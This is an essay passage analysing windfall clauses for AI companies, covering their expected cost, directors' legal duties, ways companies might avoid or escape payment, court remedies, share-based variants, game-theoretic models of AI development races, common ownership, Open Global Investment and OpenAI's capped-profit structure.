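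Money due decades from now costs a company less than money due today, because it can invest in the meantime. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay, roughly the return that investors expect from internet software companies. If A is the yearly payment, n the number of years until the first one, and p the chance that the windfall happens at all, the expected cost today is

C = p × A × 0.9ⁿ ÷ 0.1.

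Counting from 2019, n is 41. If a windfall were certain, the promise would cost about $65 billion. If the chance of a windfall were 1%, the expected cost would be $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million that year alone.

The standard way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year rather than multiply by 0.9, which gives about $1.08 billion. The difference hardly matters to the argument, since either sum is small for a company with a chance of earning trillions.

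The assumptions about timing and probability matter far more. If a company has a 10% chance of the same windfall starting in 10 years, the expected cost is about $170 billion, or $207 billion by the standard method. The higher probability multiplies the cost by 10, and the earlier date multiplies it by about 26. These figures may still be too low, because the world economy would be smaller at the earlier date, so $5 trillion would be a larger share of it and more of the profit would fall in the 20% bracket.

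Such odds are no longer far-fetched for a leading developer. By the same formula, a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, is worth about $1.74 trillion today, before tax and ignoring inflation. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly that figure in November 2026. They may have expected smaller, likelier profits, but if the price is justified by a small chance of enormous profits, a windfall clause would give away about a tenth of it.

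### Whether directors may sign

Directors must act in the interests of their company, so shareholders might object to a contract that could give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues examine this objection mainly under the law of Delaware, where more major American corporations are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, so they defer to directors who decide in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. A corporate gift must also be reasonable in size. Judges have used the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this question, the parties disagreed over whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%. The court approved the settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was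 right.

A windfall payment could be well over 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with share options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so that sum would have been an absurd salary, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth, and granting them was probably reasonable.

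The reply is persuasive when the expected cost is $649 million. At $170 billion, directors can no longer defend the clause as cheap, and would have to argue that it brings comparable benefits. They could make that case by noting, as O'Keefe and colleagues do, that a company with windfall profits might face heavy taxes or expropriation anyway, especially if AI had also caused mass unemployment. If signing reduced the chance of losing everything by ten percentage points, it would roughly pay for itself in the example above. But directors would be risking a tenth of the company's value on a political forecast, and a court might scrutinize that more closely than spending on a museum.

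O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause would not in itself breach directors' duties unless windfall profits were imminent. A company with a public purpose in its legal form should have more freedom to sign, since its directors may weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Chinese company law has stronger wording, under which companies are to "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues describe that provision as aspirational and unenforceable.

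The clause becomes harder for shareholders to challenge as time passes. Shareholders who think that directors breached their duties generally have three years from the signing to sue, and Delaware's courts have held that carrying out an old contract does not restart this period. A clause signed in 2020 would therefore be safe from most shareholder challenges by now, however large its expected cost had become. Even a shareholder who sued in time would struggle to stop the payments, because judges are reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, in this case the distributor. When shareholders challenged the sale of the energy company El Paso, for example, the court thought that they would probably win on the merits but still refused to interfere with the buyer's contract.

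### What signing reveals

A clause that costs little to sign is a weak signal of good intentions, since a cynical company could sign it too. The business judgment rule weakens the signal further, because it requires directors to believe that the clause benefits the company.

Courts defer to directors and do not check their calculations closely, so a well-meaning board could sign a clause that it expects to cost somewhat more than it brings in, provided it could point to a plausible benefit. Signing could then signal the board's good intentions, but outsiders would have trouble recognizing the signal because they cannot observe what the board privately expects.

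Critics worried that signing the clause would look like a boast that the company expected to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that signing should suggest the opposite, because the clause costs least for companies with the least chance of a windfall, and responsible directors would be more willing to sign if they did not expect to pay. This addresses the charge of boasting, but it also means that the first companies to sign may be the ones whose promises matter least.

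Signing the clause late, when a windfall looks more likely, would be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity. A company that signed with a 10% chance of a windfall within ten years would be giving up something worth $170 billion, and few cynics would do that for good publicity. Shareholders would also be harder to persuade. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would find the clause more costly and be less likely to sign it.

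The promised money can still be valuable even though the promise is a weak signal. A company discounts a payment due in 2060 to almost nothing, but the people who would receive it in 2060 would value it in full. Getting the promise early is therefore a good bargain for the public if the company eventually pays. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause is worthwhile despite the risk of moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done one good deed to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. For users, the danger is that a company could cite its promise to give away future profits when critics ask about the testing of its current products.

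### Ways to avoid paying

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause has a strong reason to avoid paying. The simplest way is to book the profits in another company in the same group. O'Keefe and colleagues would block this by binding the parent company and adding up the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. Moving profit between countries through royalties and licence fees would not reduce this total, so the clause should be harder to avoid than a national corporate tax. Ventures in which the signatory holds only a minority stake are harder to cover, since their earnings may not appear in the group's accounts in the same way.

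Another worry is that the company could pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor collects. American law allows companies to pay dividends only out of surplus, after allowing for what they owe, so if the clause is legally binding, the debt to the distributor comes first. This protection requires the promise to be binding when the obligation falls due, so a public pledge without a contract would not provide it.

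The brackets also create a loophole, because they apply to each year's profits separately. A company that earns 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.209% of a year's GWP. If it spreads the same profit evenly over both years, it owes 0.018%, less than a tenth as much. Companies have some freedom over when they record income and expenses, and more over when they invest. Averaging profits over several years before applying the brackets would remove most of the advantage of shifting them.

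If governments tax windfall profits, a company that has signed the clause could pay twice. To avoid this, O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global windfall tax should replace the company's payments. Since nobody can draft for every possible tax in advance, they would let an independent body decide later. Contract law has long had to deal with changed circumstances. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements* (2019), a guide to writing agreements that can survive the arrival of advanced AI, gives the example of a business that rents a neon sign for several years, before war brings restrictions on lighting at night. A provision for such changes is sensible, but it also gives a rich signatory a forum to argue that it should be released from its commitment.

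The most serious way to avoid the clause is to sell the technology before it makes money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. If a company's AI is worth $3 trillion, the company should refuse any lower offer, and a sale at $3 trillion would bring the distributor at least as much as waiting.

That reply assumes the price reflects what the technology will earn. John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes a deal in which it does not. Suppose insiders at company A believe one of its units will soon earn a windfall, while everyone else thinks the unit is worth $50 billion. A transfers the unit to company B, which has not signed the clause, for $50 billion of B's shares, and gives those shares to its own shareholders. If B owned little else, A's shareholders now own nearly all of B. A has recorded a gain of at most $50 billion, too small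 to trigger the clause, and B later earns the windfall without owing the distributor anything.

An ordinary cash sale might also tempt the company. Bridge suggests that a national government, being more patient than private investors, might offer a large lump sum for technology whose profits are far in the future. Managers and shareholders who want money soon might accept, even if keeping the technology would earn more.

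An older kind of windfall clause takes effect when an asset is sold. American local governments that help pay for sports arenas sometimes require a share of the gain if the owner sells the team at a large profit. The sale of a team is public, so it is easy to tell when the clause applies. An AI company's clause could similarly require any buyer of its important models to take on the same obligation. But it would be hard to define in advance which models are important, and companies would resist a rule that covered all of them.

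In a shorter paper on the clause, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that careful drafting would only partly solve these problems, and that the clause alone probably could not stop a company from deliberately breaking its obligations.

### What a court could order

The distributor can enforce the clause most easily once the company has earned windfall profits and refuses to pay, because the accounts show the profit and the schedule gives the amount. Bridge, who analyses the clause under the law of England and Wales, expects little scepticism from judges at that stage. His argument that the clause has a "remedies problem" concerns earlier breaches, such as a sale of the technology while its value is still in dispute.

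The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a sum meant to leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had kept its word. English courts award damages only for losses that were "not unlikely" when the parties signed, and they disregard possibilities that are "remote speculation". A judge may find it hard to believe that a unit sold for $50 billion was about to earn more than 1% of world output. The distributor would have to prove that it was, using technical evidence that the company controls.

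Under this rule, a company that breaks the contract can argue that the distributor has lost almost nothing, because a windfall was very improbable. Directors use the same improbability to justify signing the clause.

Economists and lawyers call it efficient breach when breaking a contract and paying damages costs less than keeping it. Suppose a company's insiders put the chance of a windfall at 10%, so that keeping the contract has an expected cost of $170 billion. If a judge puts the chance at 1%, damages come to $17 billion. If the distributor also has only an even chance of proving a breach, the company expects to pay $8.5 billion plus legal fees. The loss from refusing, L, is then far smaller than the payment it is supposed to secure. Bridge leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the scruples of its staff. Either could lead the company to keep its promise, but the promise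 would then depend on them rather than on the contract.

A court can sometimes order the company to do what it promised instead of paying damages. Lawyers call this specific performance, and Bridge sees three obstacles to it:

- Courts tend to refuse it where money seems an adequate remedy, and the clause is a promise to pay money.
- They refuse it to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise.
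- They will not force a company to break its contract with an outside buyer who acted in good faith.

The last obstacle is the hardest to remove because a court will protect the buyer in the sale that breaks the promise. Courts do enforce orders against a sham company that exists only to evade them. Under English law, they can also reverse some deals that a debtor makes to keep assets from creditors, but only if the debtor received significantly less than the assets were worth, which reopens the dispute about their value.

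Some of Bridge's proposed fixes have drawbacks that he says little about. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, so that the company could not later call it speculation. He thinks an English court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty. It would also embarrass the directors, who would have signed a statement that windfall profits were realistic while telling shareholders that the clause was cheap because such profits were unrealistic. Another proposal is to let a panel of experts set the damages. Courts rarely overturn such decisions, but the company would press for experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly. Regular inspection of the company's systems and records would help the distributor more than either proposal, but companies might not agree to it.

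Bridge wrote as a law student, considered only one legal system, and shelved the project in 2023. He recommends that an experienced barrister check his conclusions. He believes other common-law countries have broadly similar rules, but American law seems more favorable to charities on at least one point. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, many American courts enforce a promise to donate even if the charity did nothing in return, while those in California and New York require the charity to have acted in reliance on the promise. A distributor that had hired staff or persuaded other companies to sign would probably meet that requirement. That would make the promise binding, but it is unclear how much a judge would award for a windfall that has not happened yet.

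Legal rules also matter less when the defendant is very powerful. A company earning more than 1% of the world's output could outspend any distributor, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest choosing courts in countries with strong legal systems, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in the lawsuit. The first two are ordinary contract terms, but the third would have to be enforced against the company just when it had the most reason to withhold its best system.

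The distributor must also want to enforce the clause. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that had profited enormously from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits, and the people the money might have helped had no say. A trust in which every living person is a beneficiary would reduce this danger, since beneficiaries can ordinarily take trustees to court. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that charities give an outside party the contractual right to monitor and sue their managers. If that right covered a failure to collect, the outside party could sue a distributor that excused the company from paying.

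### Clauses that pay in shares

The company could promise shares instead of cash. It could agree to issue a set number of shares to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value pass a threshold. Or the nonprofit could hold contingent convertible bonds from the start. These are loans to the company that turn into shares only when a stated event occurs, in this case a windfall.

Bridge favours shares because English courts treat some kinds of shares as unique. If the distributor could not buy equivalent shares elsewhere, damages would not be an adequate substitute, so a judge would be more likely to order the company to hand over the shares. For a publicly traded company, the contract would have to create a special class of shares, since anyone can buy the ordinary ones.

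O'Keefe and colleagues have a different reason for giving the distributor shares. Investors choosing between two similar AI companies may prefer the one that hasn't promised to give away profits, and the more responsible company could then lose for lack of capital. If the distributor holds shares, the company can still attract investors by selling them preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. But this weakens the promise, because a company that can put new investors ahead of the public once can do so again. The contract would therefore have to limit how far the distributor's claim can shrink.

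When the distributor receives its shares also matters. If the company issues them only after a windfall, they give the public no protection when A passes its best unit to B, because A never reaches the threshold. A distributor that already owned 5% of A would receive 5% of the B shares given to A's shareholders, so it would keep its claim on the technology without a lawsuit. Bonds that had not yet converted would not give this protection unless their terms provided for it. Owning shares from the start is therefore much safer for the public, but it costs existing shareholders something immediately, and the clause was easy to sign because its cost was low.

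The trigger could be the company's market value instead of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call this option especially promising, because managers cannot push down the share price without upsetting shareholders. But the company might have to pay when it has no profits, and Anthropic had none when it sold shares to the public. Paying in shares suits this trigger better than paying in cash, since the company can issue shares without having earned anything.

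In any of these versions, O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor non-voting shares, partly to avoid the legal duties that Delaware imposes when control of a company changes. They acknowledge that advanced AI would stay under private control, even if the distributor became one of the company's largest owners.

### Signatories and the Windfall Trust

No major AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause, though companies have announced looser plans. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

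The fund resembles a share-based windfall clause with a much lower trigger, but two differences make it a weaker commitment. First, additions to the fund are at the board's discretion, so nobody could claim them as a debt. Second, the recipient is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). A windfall clause needs a distributor that is free to sue, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its owner.

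The Windfall Trust first set out to create an independent distributor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, developed the idea of a trust that would pay income to the most economically vulnerable first and build towards an income floor for everyone. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which introduces a talk by the project's Anna Yelizarova, describes how companies would promise the money through the clause and the trust would hold it as the property of all humanity. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it now.

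The organisation has since taken on a broader task. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the trust a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for the economic effects of AI. Its concerns now include job losses and the erosion of the tax base, according to *Adrian Brown*, IACC's speaker profile of the trust's chief executive, who previously worked in government and technology. The trust has published an atlas of social policies, which includes worker retraining and universal basic capital, the idea of giving everyone a stake in productive assets, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*.

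In July 2026 the trust and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a two-day workshop in Washington. The 46 participants came from leading AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They mapped two very different futures for AI and worked backwards to identify steps worth taking in 2026 under either, according to the Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

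This work could help governments tax or redistribute AI profits whether or not any company volunteers, and even if profits stay below 1% of GWP. Holding a company to a contract is a separate task, and a developer that wanted to sign a windfall clause now would still need a distributor with the money, independence and legal standing to sue it.

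## Whether shared winnings make competition between developers safer

Giving away a fixed share of profit might change how companies behave when they are racing each other for the same profit, though it does not change the conduct of a single company that cares only about money. Each racing company's choices depend on how much it would mind losing. If the loser also gains from the winner's success, each company has less reason to cut corners to win. Most versions of this argument build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

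### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's safety is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the system does not, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

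A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how bad the team considers a rival's win compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and e = 0.5, so the follower values the leader's success at half its own. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by going just below 0.4. Overtaking is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower overtakes unless the leader cuts its safety too. The leader can stop cutting at 0.4, because the follower would then have to drop to 0.2 to win. A 20% chance of the whole prize is worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as a 40% chance that the leader succeeds.

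In general, the leader's safety is D/e when its lead is smaller than e, and 1 when its lead is larger. In this example, the race ends in disaster 60% of the time, even though neither team wants one.

Lower enmity and a larger lead make the race safer, while more information about capabilities makes it more dangerous. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, about 19% if each knows only its own, and 23% if both know both. A team that knows a rival is just ahead can work out how small a cut in safety would let it win, whereas each cut adds only a small chance of winning for a team that doesn't know its position.

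### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to this model. The winner gives away a share t of the prize, and w, called donation enmity, is how bad the companies think the donations are compared with disaster. A high w means that a company cares little for the recipients, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier example of an owner who cuts care.

The winner now values a safe win at 1 − tw. The loser values it at (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w), because it dislikes what the winner keeps but may approve of what the winner gives away. The companies behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

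e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − tw).

If the companies in the example pledge half the prize to causes with w = 0.3, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the leader's safety rises to 0.68. The leader gives up some of the prize's value but is much more likely to receive a prize.

| | No pledge | Half the prize pledged | Just over two-thirds pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
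| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Follower's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Pledging more than this costs the leader money without making the race any safer, because its safety is already at the maximum.

Companies might also sign a pledge before anyone knows who is ahead. Bova and colleagues' baseline has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and e = 0.5. Without a pledge, each company expects a payoff of about 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut safety, and each expects 1 − w. Each company therefore gains from the pledge if w is at most about 0.42. The limit rises to 0.54 with three companies and 0.67 with five, because additional companies make the race more dangerous and lower the payoff each expects without a pledge. Five companies could gain by pledging the whole prize even to a cause they valued less than a rival's victory.

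The pledge works because the losers value the winner's donations, rather than because the winner earns less. If w = 1, meaning the losers consider the donations no better than a disaster, enmity stays at e whatever the companies pledge. The choice of recipient therefore affects safety as well as fairness. A company might cut fewer corners to beat a rival whose winnings would go to the world's poor, but it would have no such reason if they went to something it didn't value, such as a museum named after the rival's founder.

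The effect also depends on the size of the pledge. In the example, pledging a tenth of the winnings raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. A tenth is roughly the share that O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes from profits equal to 2% of gross world product.

### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues argue that the clause is credible because companies would rarely want to leave it once they learned who was ahead. This holds in the worked example, where the leader expects 0.58 with the pledge and 0.40 without it. More generally, if a leader would choose a safety level S below full safety without a pledge, it gains from a pledge when t is at least (2w − 1)/w² and at most (1 − S)/w. With S = 0.4 and w = 0.3, the leader gains from a pledge of any size. If w is 0.6 instead, it gains only when t is at least 56%, because a smaller pledge gives away money without increasing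 safety enough to make up for it.

The same formulas show when a leader would want to leave the pledge. Suppose two companies in the baseline pledge the whole prize at w = 0.4, which is a good deal for both before they know who will lead. Under the pledge, the leader expects 0.6. Without it, the leader would expect more if its lead were greater than 0.3, which happens in 72% of the model's races. In most of those races, the lead is so large that the company would have been fully safe without the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a leader may want to weaken a strong early pledge, but they say it would still prefer the original to none. In this baseline example, that holds only when the lead is below 0.3.

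The winner faces a stronger temptation after the race, when the disaster has been avoided and it can refuse to pay without making anything less safe. Refusing lets it keep the whole prize, worth 1, instead of 1 − tw, so it gains tw. In the worked example, tw is 0.15, or 15% of the prize.

If rivals expect the winner to refuse to pay, they will race as if t were zero, and the leader's safety will fall back to 0.40 before anyone has broken a promise. If they think there is a 50% chance the winner will pay, pledging half has the same effect as reliably pledging a quarter, and safety is 0.49. A windfall clause can therefore make a race safer only if rivals already believe that someone can enforce it.

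### Other assumptions of the model

Bova and colleagues assume that all the rivals join. To encourage this, they propose a clause that binds nobody until everyone has signed, so that no company gives up money while its rivals keep theirs. But one holdout, such as a laboratory backed by a foreign government, can keep the clause from taking effect. Even if only the leader in the worked example pledged half the prize, its safety would rise to 0.50 and its expected payoff to about 0.43, because the follower would have less to fear from losing.

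The model also assumes that a disaster hits every company equally and wipes out the prize. If the harm falls mainly on people outside the companies and the company that caused it keeps most of its profits, that company has less to lose from carelessness than in the model, and sharing the prize does not change that.

The assumption that safety only slows developers down is more realistic for some precautions than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. But a test that finds a fault early can save time later. Companies already have commercial reasons to take such precautions, so a pledge to share profits would add little.

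*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. This fits the idea that the danger comes from the follower's temptation to develop unsafely, although in the experiment only the winner risked a setback, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster ruins everyone.

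### When a smaller prize is enough

In a newer model, Gan (2026) reaches a different conclusion about whether the losers have to value the donations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize.

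Each company slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ (kappa) measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main scenario, this threshold is 8.3% a month. If the companies instead set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

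Reducing π from a half to a quarter, which cuts the prize by two-thirds, lowers the share of computing power spent on this research from 50% to about 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The money could go to recipients the companies care nothing about, because a losing company still has its own business. In Bova and colleagues' model, by contrast, whatever the loser gains from the winner's success shrinks along with the profit the winner keeps. Gan's assumption seems better suited to a market where several developers survive, and Bova and colleagues' to one where a single company takes nearly everything.

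A flat levy would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it would reduce the prize and the value of the ordinary businesses by the same proportion and leave π unchanged. To slow the race, the levy has to fall more heavily on the winner, so the windfall clause's high thresholds are an advantage.

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes the companies spend half their computing power on this research. The prize matters less when the danger is lower. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common pace in the 75% scenario, but 69% if racing carries a 25% risk. Both figures would be smaller if the companies already had to account for all the danger their own research creates, because the two causes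 of haste reinforce each other.

In this model, safety rules that don't change the prize have a limited effect because they also lead companies to race harder. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

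Companies may also restrain themselves without sharing winnings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe and respond to each other, and whose profits would both end in a disaster. Both race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and each has reason to hold back. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

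Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their progress, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so information only helps them judge how far to cut it. In a continuing race, information also lets a company respond quickly when its rival speeds up.

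Models differ on how much one careful company can influence the rest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race even when they expect success to leave them worse off, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe that someone else caused (UChicago Harris, 2026). In their model, a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three companies adopts the slow common pace, the risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three did.

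### Owning part of a rival

Losing would also matter less to a company if it, or its shareholders, owned part of the winner. Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. Managers who serve such investors may give some weight to rivals' profits.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose that each company values a dollar of its rival's payoff at k dollars. The leader's safety becomes

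D × (1 + k(1 − e)) ÷ (e × (1 − k)),

up to a maximum of 1. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, as before, a weight of k = 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.55. Common ownership also has an advantage over a pledge, which is that the investors already hold their shares and do not have to wait for the winner to pay them.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competition with the extreme case of shared winnings, in which the same people own every company in equal proportions and want to maximise joint profits. It finds that competing companies may release a system too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar. This can happen even where a joint owner would have chosen the best date for society. Competitors may also release too late, waiting for a rival to take the risk of trying the technology first.

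The same weight on rivals' profits can also raise prices. When a company charges more, it loses some customers to competitors, but that loss matters less to shareholders who own the competitors too. The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that fares rose on routes where the airlines' shareholders came to overlap more. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They argued that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

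This dispute also matters for safety, because overlapping shareholders who cannot influence something as routine as a fare are unlikely to persuade a developer to delay its most important product. If they do have that influence, competition between developers may become safer, but users may face higher prices. Rivals could limit the price increase by exchanging claims only on extreme profits, so that each still had every reason to compete for ordinary customers, but competition authorities would probably examine any such agreement.

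Common ownership is already widespread. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in America's roughly 500 largest listed companies, according to figures cited by Bostrom (2025) in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. They probably have less influence over AI than this suggests, because a few insiders hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. A public fund with shares in every developer would also have limited influence unless its shares carried enough votes.

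### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's paper applies shared ownership to rivalry between countries. Under Open Global Investment, companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Investors everywhere could buy shares in these companies, including governments that regard the host country as a rival. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them.

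His main example is a single American company with several classes of shares. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common set of rules for AI. A single country's holding might be capped at, say, 20%. In a version with several companies, investors could protect themselves by buying shares in all the likely winners.

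Bostrom writes that a stake in the gains would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. If it became clear that racing was extremely dangerous, the prospect of a share could be enough to persuade them. He is cautious partly because advanced AI has military uses. A government that fears falling behind in military power will not regard dividends as full compensation, so shares can only partly reduce its hostility.

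Foreign investors would also have to believe that the United States would respect their property once the company became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and a technical safeguard that keeps American data centres running only while enough foreign governments send them coded messages. Like the hostages in Williamson's account of business contracts, this safeguard would let the investors impose a loss on a partner that broke its word. But the United States would have to give other countries the power to switch off some of its most important technology. It may be unwilling to do that because the technology is so important, which is also why those countries want shares in it.

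Wide ownership would at least spread the gains further than nationalisation would. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned AGI in equal parts and nobody else owned any, it would be about 0.96. People too poor to buy shares would depend on governments, charities or pension funds to hold shares for them.

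In a preamble to the paper, Bostrom calls his model basically the status quo and says he does not hold it with great conviction. If present arrangements already come close to his model, continued racing among companies and countries suggests that open investment alone does little to restrain them.

Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite communications network, gave its member countries shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing system, and several other countries launched their own satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modeled on Intelsat but with a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. Countries would then have to agree to stop competing as well as to share the proceeds.

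### Paying other countries not to race

A leading country might offer others a share of AI's benefits in return for an agreement to pause development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause can be stable even if the states expect less harm from losing control of the technology. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits is one way to shrink that advantage, provided the loser trusts the guarantee.

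*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, draft) explains why a guarantee of money may fail when no court can hold either country to its promise. Suppose the leader promises yearly payments to a country that stays out of the race. After some years the leader is too far ahead for the other country to catch up, so it has no further reason to pay. The other country foresees this and refuses the deal. Paying everything in advance does not solve the problem, because the recipient can take the money and race anyway.

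Sharing technology can sustain a bargain between rival countries where payments fail. If the leader regularly shares some of its discoveries, the other country stays close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, which gives the leader a reason to honour the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, this can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When winning is very valuable, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. A country that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to share anything with it.

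The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the about 40 countries that have had the ability to build such weapons have done so, although military alliances also help explain the others' restraint. A similar bargain over AI would have to separate technology that is safe to share from technology that countries agree not to pursue. That may be harder than with nuclear power, because the same general-purpose AI system can serve both civilian and military purposes.

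## Limits on investors' returns and gifts of shares by AI companies

AI companies' profit-sharing arrangements have so far relied on limits to investors' returns and gifts of shares. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, then replaced the cap in 2025 with ordinary shares for its nonprofit. Anthropic has put some of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away most of theirs.

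### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit. The nonprofit would own any returns above the limit, and its board would control the partnership. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and employees. The nonprofit would then have been by far the largest beneficiary.

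The limit was a term in each investor's contract. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested after the first round, later in 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps.

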